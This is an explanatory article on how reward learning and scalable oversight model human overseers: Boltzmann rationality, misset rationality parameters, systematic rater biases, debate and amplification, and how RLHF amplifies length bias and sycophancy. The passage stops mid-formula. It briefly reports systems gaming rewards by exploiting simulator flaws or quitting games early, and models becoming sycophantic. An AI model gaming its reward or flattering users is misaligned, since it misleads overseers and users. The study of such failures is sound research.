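# Rationality assumptions about human overseers in reward learning and scalable oversight

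## What does it mean to assume that an overseer is rational?

In reward learning, an AI system infers its goal from human judgments or behaviour, rather than getting the goal as a formula from a programmer. Developers use it because most goals are hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate household robot, and the substitutes people write tend to reward behaviour they didn't intend. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions systems that earned high scores by exploiting flaws in a simulator, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

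People who cannot define a good answer can often pick the better of two, and developers of large language models rely on that ability. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgments at every stage of development: people curate the training data, state preferences between outputs, audit the finished systems and supervise them in use. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement" and warns that mistakes people make under time pressure pass into the system through training.

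An overseer is a person whose judgments train or check an AI system. The true reward, written R*, is the value an option has by the overseer's own standards after full and informed reflection. The system has no access to R*, so a training procedure infers a learned reward from a record of the overseer's choices, and further training pushes the system to raise that score. Inferring a reward from choices requires an assumption about how a person with given values would choose. If the overseer always picked the best option, a single choice would show which of two options they value more, but if they picked at random, no number of choices would show this. Real overseers fall somewhere in between, and calling them "rational" in this literature means making a particular assumption about how their choices depend on their values.

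### Comparisons and demonstrations

For language models, the usual data are comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the person preferred that answer. Engineers fit a reward model to many such pairs. The reward model is often a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Fitting raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point, because otherwise it may find answers that the reward model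 overrates. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Inverse reinforcement learning also treats behaviour as evidence. The system watches what a person does and looks for a reward under which those actions make sense. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and searched for a reward based on road types, speeds and turns that would explain the drivers' routes. Too many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every route optimal, so it is consistent with any driver. To choose among the rewards, they needed an assumption about how drivers choose routes. They assumed that routes with equal reward are equally likely and that routes with higher reward are exponentially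 more likely. On average, the routes they predicted shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72% for a predictor that picked the fastest route.

That is a good predictive result, but predicting what drivers do doesn't require knowing what they value. A penalty on a shortcut predicts a driver's behavior equally well whether the driver dislikes the shortcut or has never noticed it.

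Kaufmann and colleagues give further reasons why many developers prefer comparisons to demonstrations. Good demonstrations are not always available, a system that learns from them struggles to do better than the demonstrator, and people often do not behave as they would want a machine to. Comparisons ease all of these problems, but they still require a rule that links choice to value, and researchers have mostly used the same rule for comparisons and demonstrations.

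### The Boltzmann-rational model

The rule takes its name from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energy of particles has the same shape. An overseer faces a set of options, and each option c has a reward r(c). The Boltzmann-rational model is the assumption that

P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(c)),

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": take exp(β · r) for every option, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β stands for how reliably the overseer picks the better option. With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

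P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logistic curve, and the two-option case is called the Bradley–Terry model. The log odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing the other option) equal β times the difference in reward. For a difference of 1, the numbers are as follows.

| β | Chance of choosing the better option | Odds |
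|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |

A larger difference has the same effect as a larger β. With β at 1 and a difference of 3, the overseer chooses the better option 95% of the time. Mistakes are therefore common when little is at stake and become rare as the stakes rise, which is a large part of the model's appeal.

To learn a reward from comparisons, designers look for the scores that, under the formula, make the recorded choices most probable. Liu and colleagues point out that even unlimited data of this kind can identify only differences in reward, because adding ten to every score leaves every probability the same. The data don't determine the scale of the rewards either. Because β multiplies the reward, doubling β and halving all the rewards leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues write the formula without β, which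 amounts to fixing β at 1 and letting the size of the scores reflect the overseer's reliability. This is harmless when all the judgments are about equally reliable, but less so when a designer sets β wrongly or mixes judgments of different quality.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the version for any number of options from an axiom, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which others are available. Hamilton and colleagues credit the statistician I. J. Good with another derivation, which requires odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a judge prefers A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, the judge must prefer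 A to C at 6 to 1. Preferences that meet this requirement for all options follow the Bradley–Terry model.

These derivations came from settings that differ from oversight in one respect. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* lists the method's main uses as food technology, marketing research and sport. A food company that wants to know which soup people pick has no reason to ask whether the tasters picked correctly, because any preference for salt is part of what it wants to learn. With an overseer, there is a further fact, R*, which the choices may get wrong.

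### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Researchers have since applied the same formula well beyond comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, noticed that it needs only a set of options and a reward for each, and that almost anything a person does around a robot can supply both.

Pressing a robot's off switch has no reward in itself, because the reward attaches to what the robot does. But the person has two options, and each leads to some behaviour. If they press the switch, the robot stands still for the rest of its time, and if they leave it alone, the robot carries on as planned. Jeon and colleagues call the link from options to behaviour a grounding function. With it, a press counts as an ordinary comparison in which the person chose the robot standing still over the robot carrying on. The table shows how Jeon and colleagues interpret six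 kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Options the person chose among | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press, or leave alone | Standing still, or carrying on |
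| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any path that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Praise or blame | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

Treating an instruction as a choice among possible sentences lets a robot infer more than the literal meaning. "Do not go into the water" is literally consistent with never moving, but the robot can reason that a person who wanted it to stay put would have said so. The formula also lets a designer pool evidence. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, the designer can multiply their probabilities, each computed with its own β, so that one belief about the reward draws on a demonstration, two corrections and a press of the off switch.

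The designer has to guess the set of options, and Jeon and colleagues admit that a wrong guess may damage the inference. An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. Three routes with the same reward lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first turn. If the driver chooses among whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If the driver chooses turn by turn, the separate route has a probability of one half and the others one quarter each. The formula and the rewards are the same in both cases, but a learner that assumed one kind of driver and observed the other would conclude that some routes were better than they are. Jeon and colleagues also warn more broadly that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

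### Settling for good enough

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential curve for people's choices starting from an idea of the economist Herbert Simon. He held that people rarely search for the best option and instead "satisfice", meaning that they take something good enough.

Suppose, then, that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an amount ε on average:

Σ P(c) · r(c) = max r(c) − ε.

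This condition alone does not determine the probability of each choice. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the person averages 1.5, so that ε is 0.5. The person might take the best option half the time and the middle one otherwise, or the best option three quarters of the time and the worst one otherwise. Both patterns satisfy the condition, but each assumes without evidence that the person never takes one of the options.

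The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for such cases. Entropy, −Σ P(c) · log P(c), measures how spread out a distribution is, and the rule is to take the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows, so as to build in nothing else. To find it, one maximises the entropy subject to two constraints, that the probabilities sum to one and that the average reward comes out right. The standard method (Lagrange multipliers) attaches a number to each constraint and sets the derivative to zero, which leaves

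log P(c) = β · r(c) + constant.

Taking exponentials gives the Boltzmann formula, where β is the Lagrange multiplier on the reward constraint. In the example, β is about 0.83 and the probabilities are 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. Each one-unit drop in reward divides the probability by about 2.3.

Each shortfall ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger ε means a smaller β. As ε approaches zero, β grows without limit and the person approaches perfect choice. When ε equals the shortfall of someone who picks at random, β is 0. For larger ε, β is negative, which means the person favours bad options and does worse than chance.

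It is easy to take more from this derivation than it contains. It is an argument about what to assume when the average shortfall is the only thing one knows, and it offers no evidence that people's mistakes really have this pattern. Somebody who knows more should assume something else. If the overseer's picks also run longer than their rewards can explain, the same principle, given that extra fact, yields exp(β · reward + γ · length), with a second number γ for the pull of length. The plain formula is right about a satisficing overseer only if nothing other than reward pulls on the choice. (There is also a derivation from the cost of paying attention, with conditions of its own.)

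### Random and systematic error

A teacher marking a stack of essays might give one essay a point too many and the next a point too few, with no pattern. This is random error, and most of it would disappear if she marked the stack ten times and averaged the marks. If she also gives neat handwriting an extra point without realising it, that is systematic error. It goes in the same direction every time, so the average would still include the extra point.

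If an overseer picks the better of two answers 73% of the time, and each judgment is independent, the majority of 101 judgments is practically certain to be right. But suppose that on a particular pair the worse answer sounds more confident, and the overseer therefore picks it 60% of the time. The majority of 101 judgments is then wrong about 98% of the time, so collecting more judgments on that pair makes the wrong result more likely.

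The Boltzmann-rational model allows only random error. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the overseer forms an impression of each option equal to its reward plus noise, then picks the option with the higher impression, provided the noise has a certain bell-like shape. The noise is equally likely to favour either option, so for any β above zero, the better option wins more than half the time on every pair. The model therefore rules out pairs on which overseers usually prefer the worse option, and a learner that encounters such a pair must score the worse option higher. A negative β does not help, because it would reverse the overseer's judgment on every pair, while real biases affect only some questions.

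Researchers broadly agree that overseers make both kinds of error. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, names idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error in training. The problem may be worst in the work that matters most for safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, involves many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. It is still unclear how much harm these errors do and what can offset them.

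### Debate and amplification

One response is to avoid asking people for judgments they are bad at making. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. Two proposals from 2018 still shape the field.

In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Each states an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow the one line of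 dispute that the two sides could not settle, rather than survey every argument about every destination. The proposal depends on the paper's claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth.

In amplification, the overseer breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer those, and the overseer combines the answers. The system then learns to imitate the answers they produce together, which makes it more helpful in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, illustrate how this might work with a comparison of two designs for a city's transit system. No one person can compare the designs at a glance, but subquestions about cost, usefulness and risk are easier, and each can be divided further, into questions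 such as how long people wait on a given route. At first the system answers at random and the overseer does all the work. Later the system can answer simple questions, then questions made up of simple questions, and so on. For this to work, a person coordinating several copies must be able to do at least slightly better than one copy alone.

Neither method includes a formula for human choice, and Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage. Amplification doesn't need a model of human thought, but they argue that inverse reinforcement learning would need one to learn from people's behaviour what they would want in tasks beyond their understanding. The model would have to be accurate enough to correct for people's limitations. Data could not determine such a model, because nobody observes the true preferences needed to check it.

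Scalable oversight still assumes that people can judge simple questions reliably. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one lemma, then to one step of that lemma, until the judge has only a simple inference to check. If the judge gets that inference wrong, everything that depends on it goes wrong too. Amplification similarly depends on the answers to the smallest questions and on how the overseer combines them. Irving and colleagues note that the two methods make similar assumptions about humans. UK AISI describes the idea behind all scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

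This assumption is in one way more believable than Boltzmann rationality. Under the Boltzmann formula, an overseer's accuracy depends on how much better one option is. Suppose one of two programs contains a hidden security hole. The difference in true reward is enormous, so the formula predicts that the overseer will almost always choose the safe one, but an overseer who cannot find the hole will do no better than chance. Debate and amplification instead assume that accuracy depends on how simple the question is. In a debate, the overseer only has to recognise the hole after a debater has pointed to the line.

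But people can also get simple questions wrong, and not always at random. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the person as a human oracle, an idealised function that returns an answer to any question. If the oracle is noisy, a debate protocol can ask it the same question repeatedly. If it is systematically wrong about a question, the protocol has to reach the right answer through other questions. This is possible only if the oracle doesn't make too many errors, which UK AISI notes is also an assumption.

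## What happens when the rationality parameter is set wrongly?

Designers rarely know β. Many leave it out of the formula, which sets it to 1, and others pick a plausible number and use it for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022) found both practices in earlier work and asked whether they do any harm. Whether they do depends largely on what else the learner can adjust to make up for a wrong β.

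### When only the scale changes

Suppose that all the data are comparisons, that one constant β describes the overseer, and that the supply of labels is unlimited. Write β̂ for the value the designer assumes and r̂ for the learned reward. The labels show how often the overseer prefers A to B, and so fix the log odds, which equal β · (R*(A) − R*(B)). The learner has to account for the same log odds with β̂ · (r̂(A) − r̂(B)). Setting the two equal gives

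r̂ = (β/β̂) · R* + constant.

If β is 1 and the designer assumes 4, every learned difference is a quarter of its true size, but the ranking of the options stays the same. The data cannot expose the mistake, because only the product β × reward is identifiable. As *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains, a very rational agent playing for low stakes behaves exactly like an irrational one playing for high stakes. (Skalse and Abate have a theorem on β for the case of demonstrations.)

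The scale of the learned reward matters once someone adds the reward to a quantity with its own units, such as money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies a payment scheme that does this and shows that the relative error in β̂, the estimated rationality parameter, carries over to the rewards. If the designer overestimates β by 25%, every difference between learned rewards is 20% too small.

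In RLHF, the other quantity is the penalty for leaving the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. Call the strength of the penalty λ. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

(The source uses β for 1/λ, which is unrelated to rationality.) Using the rescaled reward in this formula is equivalent to keeping the true reward and changing the penalty from λ to λ · β̂/β. For example, if the reference model gives two answers equally often, their true rewards differ by 1, and λ is 0.5, then with the right β the trained model gives the better answer 7.4 times as often as the worse one. This ratio falls to 2.7 if the designer assumes twice the true β, and rises to 55 if the designer assumes half of it.

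So in this setting, underestimating β makes training more aggressive. Halpern and colleagues warn that a weak penalty can magnify errors that looked minor when the reward was learned, so this is dangerous if the reward model has other faults. In practice the effect may be small. Developers can adjust λ after seeing how the model behaves, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that they usually normalise the reward model's outputs before training on them. If they rescale the outputs to a standard spread, the factor β/β̂ cancels out.

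### Seven labels out of ten

The rescaling argument holds only if the learner is free to shrink or stretch the reward, and many learners are not. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that A is better than B by 1 or worse by 1, and starts with even odds. It then sees ten labels, seven of which favour A.

Each label for A multiplies the odds that A is better by exp(β̂), and each label for B divides them by the same amount. With seven labels for A and three for B, the odds are therefore exp(4β̂) to 1. They are about 30 to 1 if β̂ is 0.85, which describes an overseer who picks the better option 70% of the time, and about 500 million to 1 if β̂ is 5. Yet someone who chose by tossing a coin would have about a one in six chance of picking A at least seven times out of ten.

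The labels are evidence that 5 is wrong. An overseer with that β would make a mistake on fewer than one judgment in a hundred, and would make three or more in a set of ten only about once in 29,000 sets. But the learner holds β fixed and compares only the two rewards, so it can't detect that both explain the labels badly. If it could also fit the size of the difference, it would estimate 0.17, and the error in β would become an error in the reward's scale. Because the size is fixed at 1, the error makes the learner overconfident instead.

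False confidence does the most damage when data are scarce. If the overseer's real β is 0.85, the majority of three labels will favor the worse option 22% of the time. If the split is two to one, a learner with the correct β̂ gives that option odds of 2.3 to 1 of being better, and a few more labels can easily reverse that. A learner with a β̂ of 5 gives it odds of 148 to 1, and a robot might reasonably act on those odds. With hundreds of labels, the majority would almost certainly be right, and both learners would choose the better option.

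In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern with demonstrations. They simulated demonstrators at four levels of reliability, from random to optimal, in gridworlds (small maps that an agent crosses square by square). They then trained learners on 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, assuming each of the four levels in turn. When demonstrations were few, the learners did best by assuming a demonstrator less reliable than the real one. A low β̂ gives each observation less weight, so a few unrepresentative ones cannot move the learner far from its starting estimate.

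### Mixed feedback and self-chosen questions

When a designer combines several kinds of feedback and wrongly assumes the same β for all of them, the learned reward makes the wrong trade-offs, and more data doesn't correct them. Suppose a passenger values comfort and speed equally. The designer learns about comfort from careful comparisons, where the passenger's β is 1, and about speed from hurried demonstrations, where it is 0.2. If the designer assumes 1 for both, the rescaling formula applies to each weight separately, so the weight on comfort is correct but the weight on speed is a fifth of its true size. The car will then give up far too much speed for a little comfort, and multiplying both weights by the same number won't change that.

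With little data, a wrong rationality parameter can reverse the learner's conclusion. Suppose the learner has the ten labels, seven of which favour A, and also 15 hurried demonstrations, ten of which favour B. With the right values, 0.85 for labels and 0.2 for demonstrations, the odds are 11 to 1 that A is better. With a value of 1 for both, the odds are 2.7 to 1 that B is better, because the learner gives each hurried demonstration as much weight as a more careful label.

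A learner that chooses its own questions uses β̂ both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative feedback when a person is highly reliable, while comparisons are more informative when the person is not. An unreliable demonstrator may take any of many paths, most of which reveal little about the reward, but a comparison can limit the choice to two informative paths. If β̂ is wrong, the learner may therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback.

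Ghosal and colleagues also separated the two uses of β, choosing questions and interpreting answers, by giving simulated learners the correct value for only one of them. In one test, the simulated person was poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and excellent at comparisons (β = 10), while the learner's default was 1 for both. Much of the harm came from choosing the wrong questions. In another test, the default of 10 was too high for every type of feedback, and demonstrations were the most reliable type. The learner mostly asked for demonstrations even with the wrong β, and the harm came from trusting them too much.

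A learner can sometimes learn more from a less reliable person. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. The right recommendation depends on how much more relevant one kind is than another. A near-perfect professor always ranks applied papers above benchmark papers, so the system can't learn the size of the difference from those answers. A noisier professor makes mistakes, and makes fewer when the difference is larger, so the system can infer the difference from how often the mistakes occur, but only by using β̂.

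*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It describes a method that selects both the conversations to label and the people to label them. In a simulation, the method's performance stayed stable when random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 were added to each person's β. However, the simulation used the altered values only to select conversations and people, so it did not test the effect of using a wrong β to interpret the answers.

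### Why overestimating does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a ten-by-ten grid whose squares came in four colours. A reward gave each colour a value, and the learner had to infer the values from five pieces of feedback, which could be demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop a robot. All the candidate rewards had the same overall size, so the learner could not offset a wrong β̂ by rescaling the reward. The measure was regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that a robot loses by following the learned reward.

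One experiment compared a learner that assumed the rationality parameter β was 1 with one that used a fitted value and one that had the true value. The fitted learner did about as well as the one with the true β. The learner that assumed β was 1 did much worse when the simulated person was less reliable than it assumed. When the person was more reliable, its reward estimates were less accurate, but it still behaved almost as well as the others.

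Part of the explanation is how the learner interprets a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues show that when a person picks an option whose reward is 1 lower than the best option's, the learner's model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂) under the true reward. This limit is 37% for a β̂ of 1, 0.7% for a β̂ of 5, and less than one in 20,000 for a β̂ of 10, so a single mistake can lead the learner to nearly rule out the true reward. An underestimate instead makes the learner slower to reach a conclusion, and more feedback makes up for that.

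They also offer a proof that if the person never errs, the true reward is a best fit whatever β̂ is, but this claim is too strong. If one candidate reward puts A ahead of B by 0.1 and another by 1, the second is the better fit to a person who always picks A at any finite β̂ above zero, even when the first is true. Still, both candidates put A first, which may be why underestimating β does so little harm to behaviour. Their advice to err on the low side when β is uncertain is better supported by the experiments than by this proof.

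### Biases that a fitted β can absorb

Real people are biased as well as noisy, so Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with simulated people who each had one of three biases. A myopic person gives too little weight to later rewards. A person with an extremal bias attends to the most intense moments of an experience and neglects the rest. An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and the same model with the sign reversed gives a pessimist. Each simulated person had a β of 1 relative to their distorted view of value, so no β correctly describes their choices relative to the true reward.

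For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and the extremal bias but made no difference under optimism. When a person had both myopia and the extremal bias, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting β also helped with myopic comparisons but did little for myopic decisions to stop the robot.

A single number for random error can help even when the person's errors come from a bias. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead chooses well when near and distant rewards favor the same choice, but often chooses badly when they conflict. Over many tasks they look like a less reliable version of a far-sighted person, so the fitted β is low and the learner draws weaker conclusions from everything they do. Much of the benefit seems to come from this general caution. With myopic demonstrators, lowering the default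 β from 1 to 0.5 closed part of the gap without any fitting, and raising it to 5 widened the gap.

But a learner that assumes a cautious β still doesn't know in which direction the person is biased. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give the example of a person who heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because a better one at the top is beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much worse than the top one. In their experiments, modelling a biased person as Boltzmann-rational did more harm than the differences between the biases. But they assumed a β of 10 throughout, so some of that harm may have come from overestimating β rather than from ignoring the bias.

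A low β̂ also loses its protective effect as data accumulate, so it only delays the learner's confidence in a wrong hypothesis. In the earlier case, the overseer picks the worse answer 60% of the time because it sounds more confident. After 100 labels, a learner that weighs the same two hypotheses with β̂ at 0.85 favors the wrong one by about 24 million to 1. With β̂ at 0.1, the odds are only 7 to 1 after 100 labels, but they reach about 500 million to 1 after 1,000.

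Ghosal and colleagues tested the limits of fitting β in two ways. They first checked whether the best β̂ stayed the same across rewards, because a value fitted on one task is of little use if it doesn't transfer to others. It was stable for myopia and much less so for optimism. They also measured how closely Boltzmann-rational behaviour under each candidate reward matched the biased behaviour. The candidates all matched about equally badly under extreme optimism and about equally well under extreme myopia. In both cases the behaviour no longer distinguished the true reward from the others, and no choice of β could recover that information. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes more generally that a model that can't explain what people do when the reward is known can't be used to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

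### A test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven volunteers. They told each volunteer what the colours were worth, under five different rewards, and collected five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction unless the volunteer pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how long each path spent on each colour. To test each reward, they fitted β on the other four.

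Fitting the rationality parameter improved on the default value for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and most clearly when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which the volunteers answered almost perfectly.

This supports fitting a separate β for each type of feedback, at least where one type is much harder to give. It is weaker evidence about how often such differences in difficulty occur, since this one was built into the interface. The p-values also call for some caution, because the 35 trials came from seven people who did five each, and a test that treats the trials as independent will overstate the certainty.

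### Reading meaning into the type of feedback

When an overseer can intervene in several ways, the choice of intervention can be informative. Jeon and colleagues imagine a robot that is about to cross lava. The person can push it onto a different path or switch it off. If every push would still send it through lava, someone who thinks about the options will switch it off. The robot can infer more if it considers that the person chose this over a push than if it considers the switch-off alone. They model the choice between types of feedback with the same exponential formula and a separate rationality parameter, β₀.

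They then tested the effect of a wrong β₀ by simulating people whose true β₀ was 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5 and learners that assumed values from 0 to 10, averaging the results over 50 random rewards. If the person chose with at least moderate care, a wrong β₀ changed the learner's beliefs very little. But if the true β₀ was 0, meaning the person picked a type of feedback at random, assuming deliberate choice badly distorted the learner's beliefs and led to high regret.

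This could also happen outside a simulation. Somebody may switch a robot off because the button is nearby, or because nobody told them that they could push the arm. A learner that assumes the person chose deliberately will treat this as evidence that every push would have been worse. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption for people who show little sign of choosing deliberately. This discards some information, but it keeps the learner from drawing unsupported conclusions.

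### Why estimating β takes a task with a known reward

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that estimating β, rather than assuming a value, requires a calibration reward, meaning a task where the designer already knows what each option is worth. This is because choices reveal only the product β × reward.

β is easy to calculate when the difference in reward is known. If A is better than B by 2 and the overseer picks A 88% of the time, the log odds of picking A are 2, so β is 1. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from four known rewards and five pieces of feedback on each, choosing the β̂ that made the feedback most probable. In their simulations, the fitted value was off by about 0.05 on average. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) uses a closely related model and sets its parameter from the rate at which comparisons agree with the true order of the items.

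*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates crowdworkers' relative reliability from their comparisons alone, without a reference task. If one worker's log odds are consistently twice another's on the same pairs, that worker's β is twice as large, whatever the rewards are. But reversing the sign of every reward and every β would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so something outside the data has to establish that most workers do better than chance. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead fixes the scale by convention, requiring the weights in the reward to be non-negative and add up to one. Sufficiently varied comparisons then determine both the weights and β. This β still mixes reliability with strength of feeling, because the convention gives the same total weight to someone who cares a great deal and someone who hardly cares.

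Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in calibration. They had to tell people what to value and trust them to act on it, and they leave open how to estimate β where this is impractical. Crowdwork platforms usually use questions with known answers instead, but Shejole and colleagues point out that such question sets are costly and often unavailable. The problem is worse for scalable oversight, because the tasks with known answers are mostly ones that people can already check. Overseers are likely to be more reliable on those tasks than on the ones for which developers need help. A β̂ fitted on the easy tasks would then be too high for the hard ones, and overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it.

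## What does the learner recover when the overseer's errors are systematic?

A wrong β mostly changes how much weight a learner gives each judgment, while a consistent bias changes what the judgments are evidence of. If overseers reliably favor longer answers, or answers that agree with the person asking, the learner cannot distinguish that bias from a real preference using the labels alone, so the bias becomes part of the learned reward.

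### A bias that fits the model perfectly

Suppose that an overseer's log odds of choosing A over B are

β · (R*(A) − R*(B)) + b(A) − b(B),

where b(A) is an extra pull that A has on the overseer for reasons unrelated to its value. The pull is a difference between two scores, so the whole expression is one too, and a Bradley–Terry model with β̂ set to 1 fits it exactly with

r̂ = βR* + b + constant.

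The fit leaves no residual error from which the designer could detect the overseer's bias. Changing the rationality parameter β̂ rescales the true reward and the bias together, so it cannot remove the bias while keeping the true reward.

Suppose an overseer with a β of 1 compares a short answer worth 1.0 with an answer 400 words longer worth 0.6. Every extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the log odds that the overseer picks an answer, although on reflection the overseer would not count length in its favour. The longer answer loses 0.4 on merit and gains 0.8 from its length, so the log odds are 0.4 in its favour and the overseer picks it about 60% of the time. As more labels are collected, the learner converges on scoring the longer answer 0.4 above the short one, when it should be 0.4 below.

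Adding more answers does not expose the problem. Suppose a third answer is 200 words longer than the short one and worth 0.9, so that the learned scores are 1.0, 1.3 and 1.4 from shortest to longest. The log odds are 0.3 for the middle answer over the shortest, 0.1 for the longest over the middle, and 0.4 for the longest over the shortest. The first two log odds add up to the third, which means the corresponding odds multiply. These biased preferences therefore meet I. J. Good's condition for the Bradley–Terry model as well as unbiased ones would.

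Testing the reward model on fresh labels doesn't reveal the bias either if the same kind of overseer supplies them. On the first pair, the biased reward predicts 60% of new labels correctly, and the true reward would predict only 40%. The bias is also hard to see in easy comparisons, because an extra 400 words reverses the result only when the longer answer is less than 0.8 worse.

Some systematic errors do less damage. If an overseer favours whichever answer appears first, a designer can randomise the order, and the better answer will still win more than half the time. The learned differences between answers will be too small but have the right sign. Randomising works because the bias depends on an answer's position rather than on the answer itself.

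Whether a more careful overseer would help depends on where the bias comes from. If length adds a fixed 0.8 to the log odds of choosing the longer answer, and β rises from 1 to 3, the overseer picks the better, shorter answer 60% of the time. But if the overseer mistakes length for quality, β multiplies the mistake too, and at β = 3 the overseer would pick the worse answer 77% of the time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers temporary shifts in what raters reward when their work leaves them under strain. If these shifts are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act like random error and tend to average out. If working conditions keep pushing raters in the same direction, the bias survives averaging even when no rater influences another. Quality checks that measure agreement between raters are common, but they can easily miss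 a bias the raters share. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for an audit, and has no data yet on how often it happens.

### Optimising a reward that contains the bias

RLHF reweights each answer by exp(r̂/λ), so the damage depends on the penalty strength λ. If the starting model gives the short answer and the 400-word-longer one equally often, training on the biased reward makes the odds of the longer answer over the short one exp(Δr̂/λ), where Δr̂ is the longer answer's learned reward minus the short one's.

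| Penalty strength λ | Share of longer, worse answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.61 |

When the penalty weight λ is 1, the model makes the mistake as often as the overseers do. With a weaker penalty, it makes the mistake more often, and the true reward falls as the learned reward rises.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general account of this process. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. They take prompts that convey a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r̂/λ) over agreeing and correcting answers. Training changes the share of agreeing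 answers by

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀.

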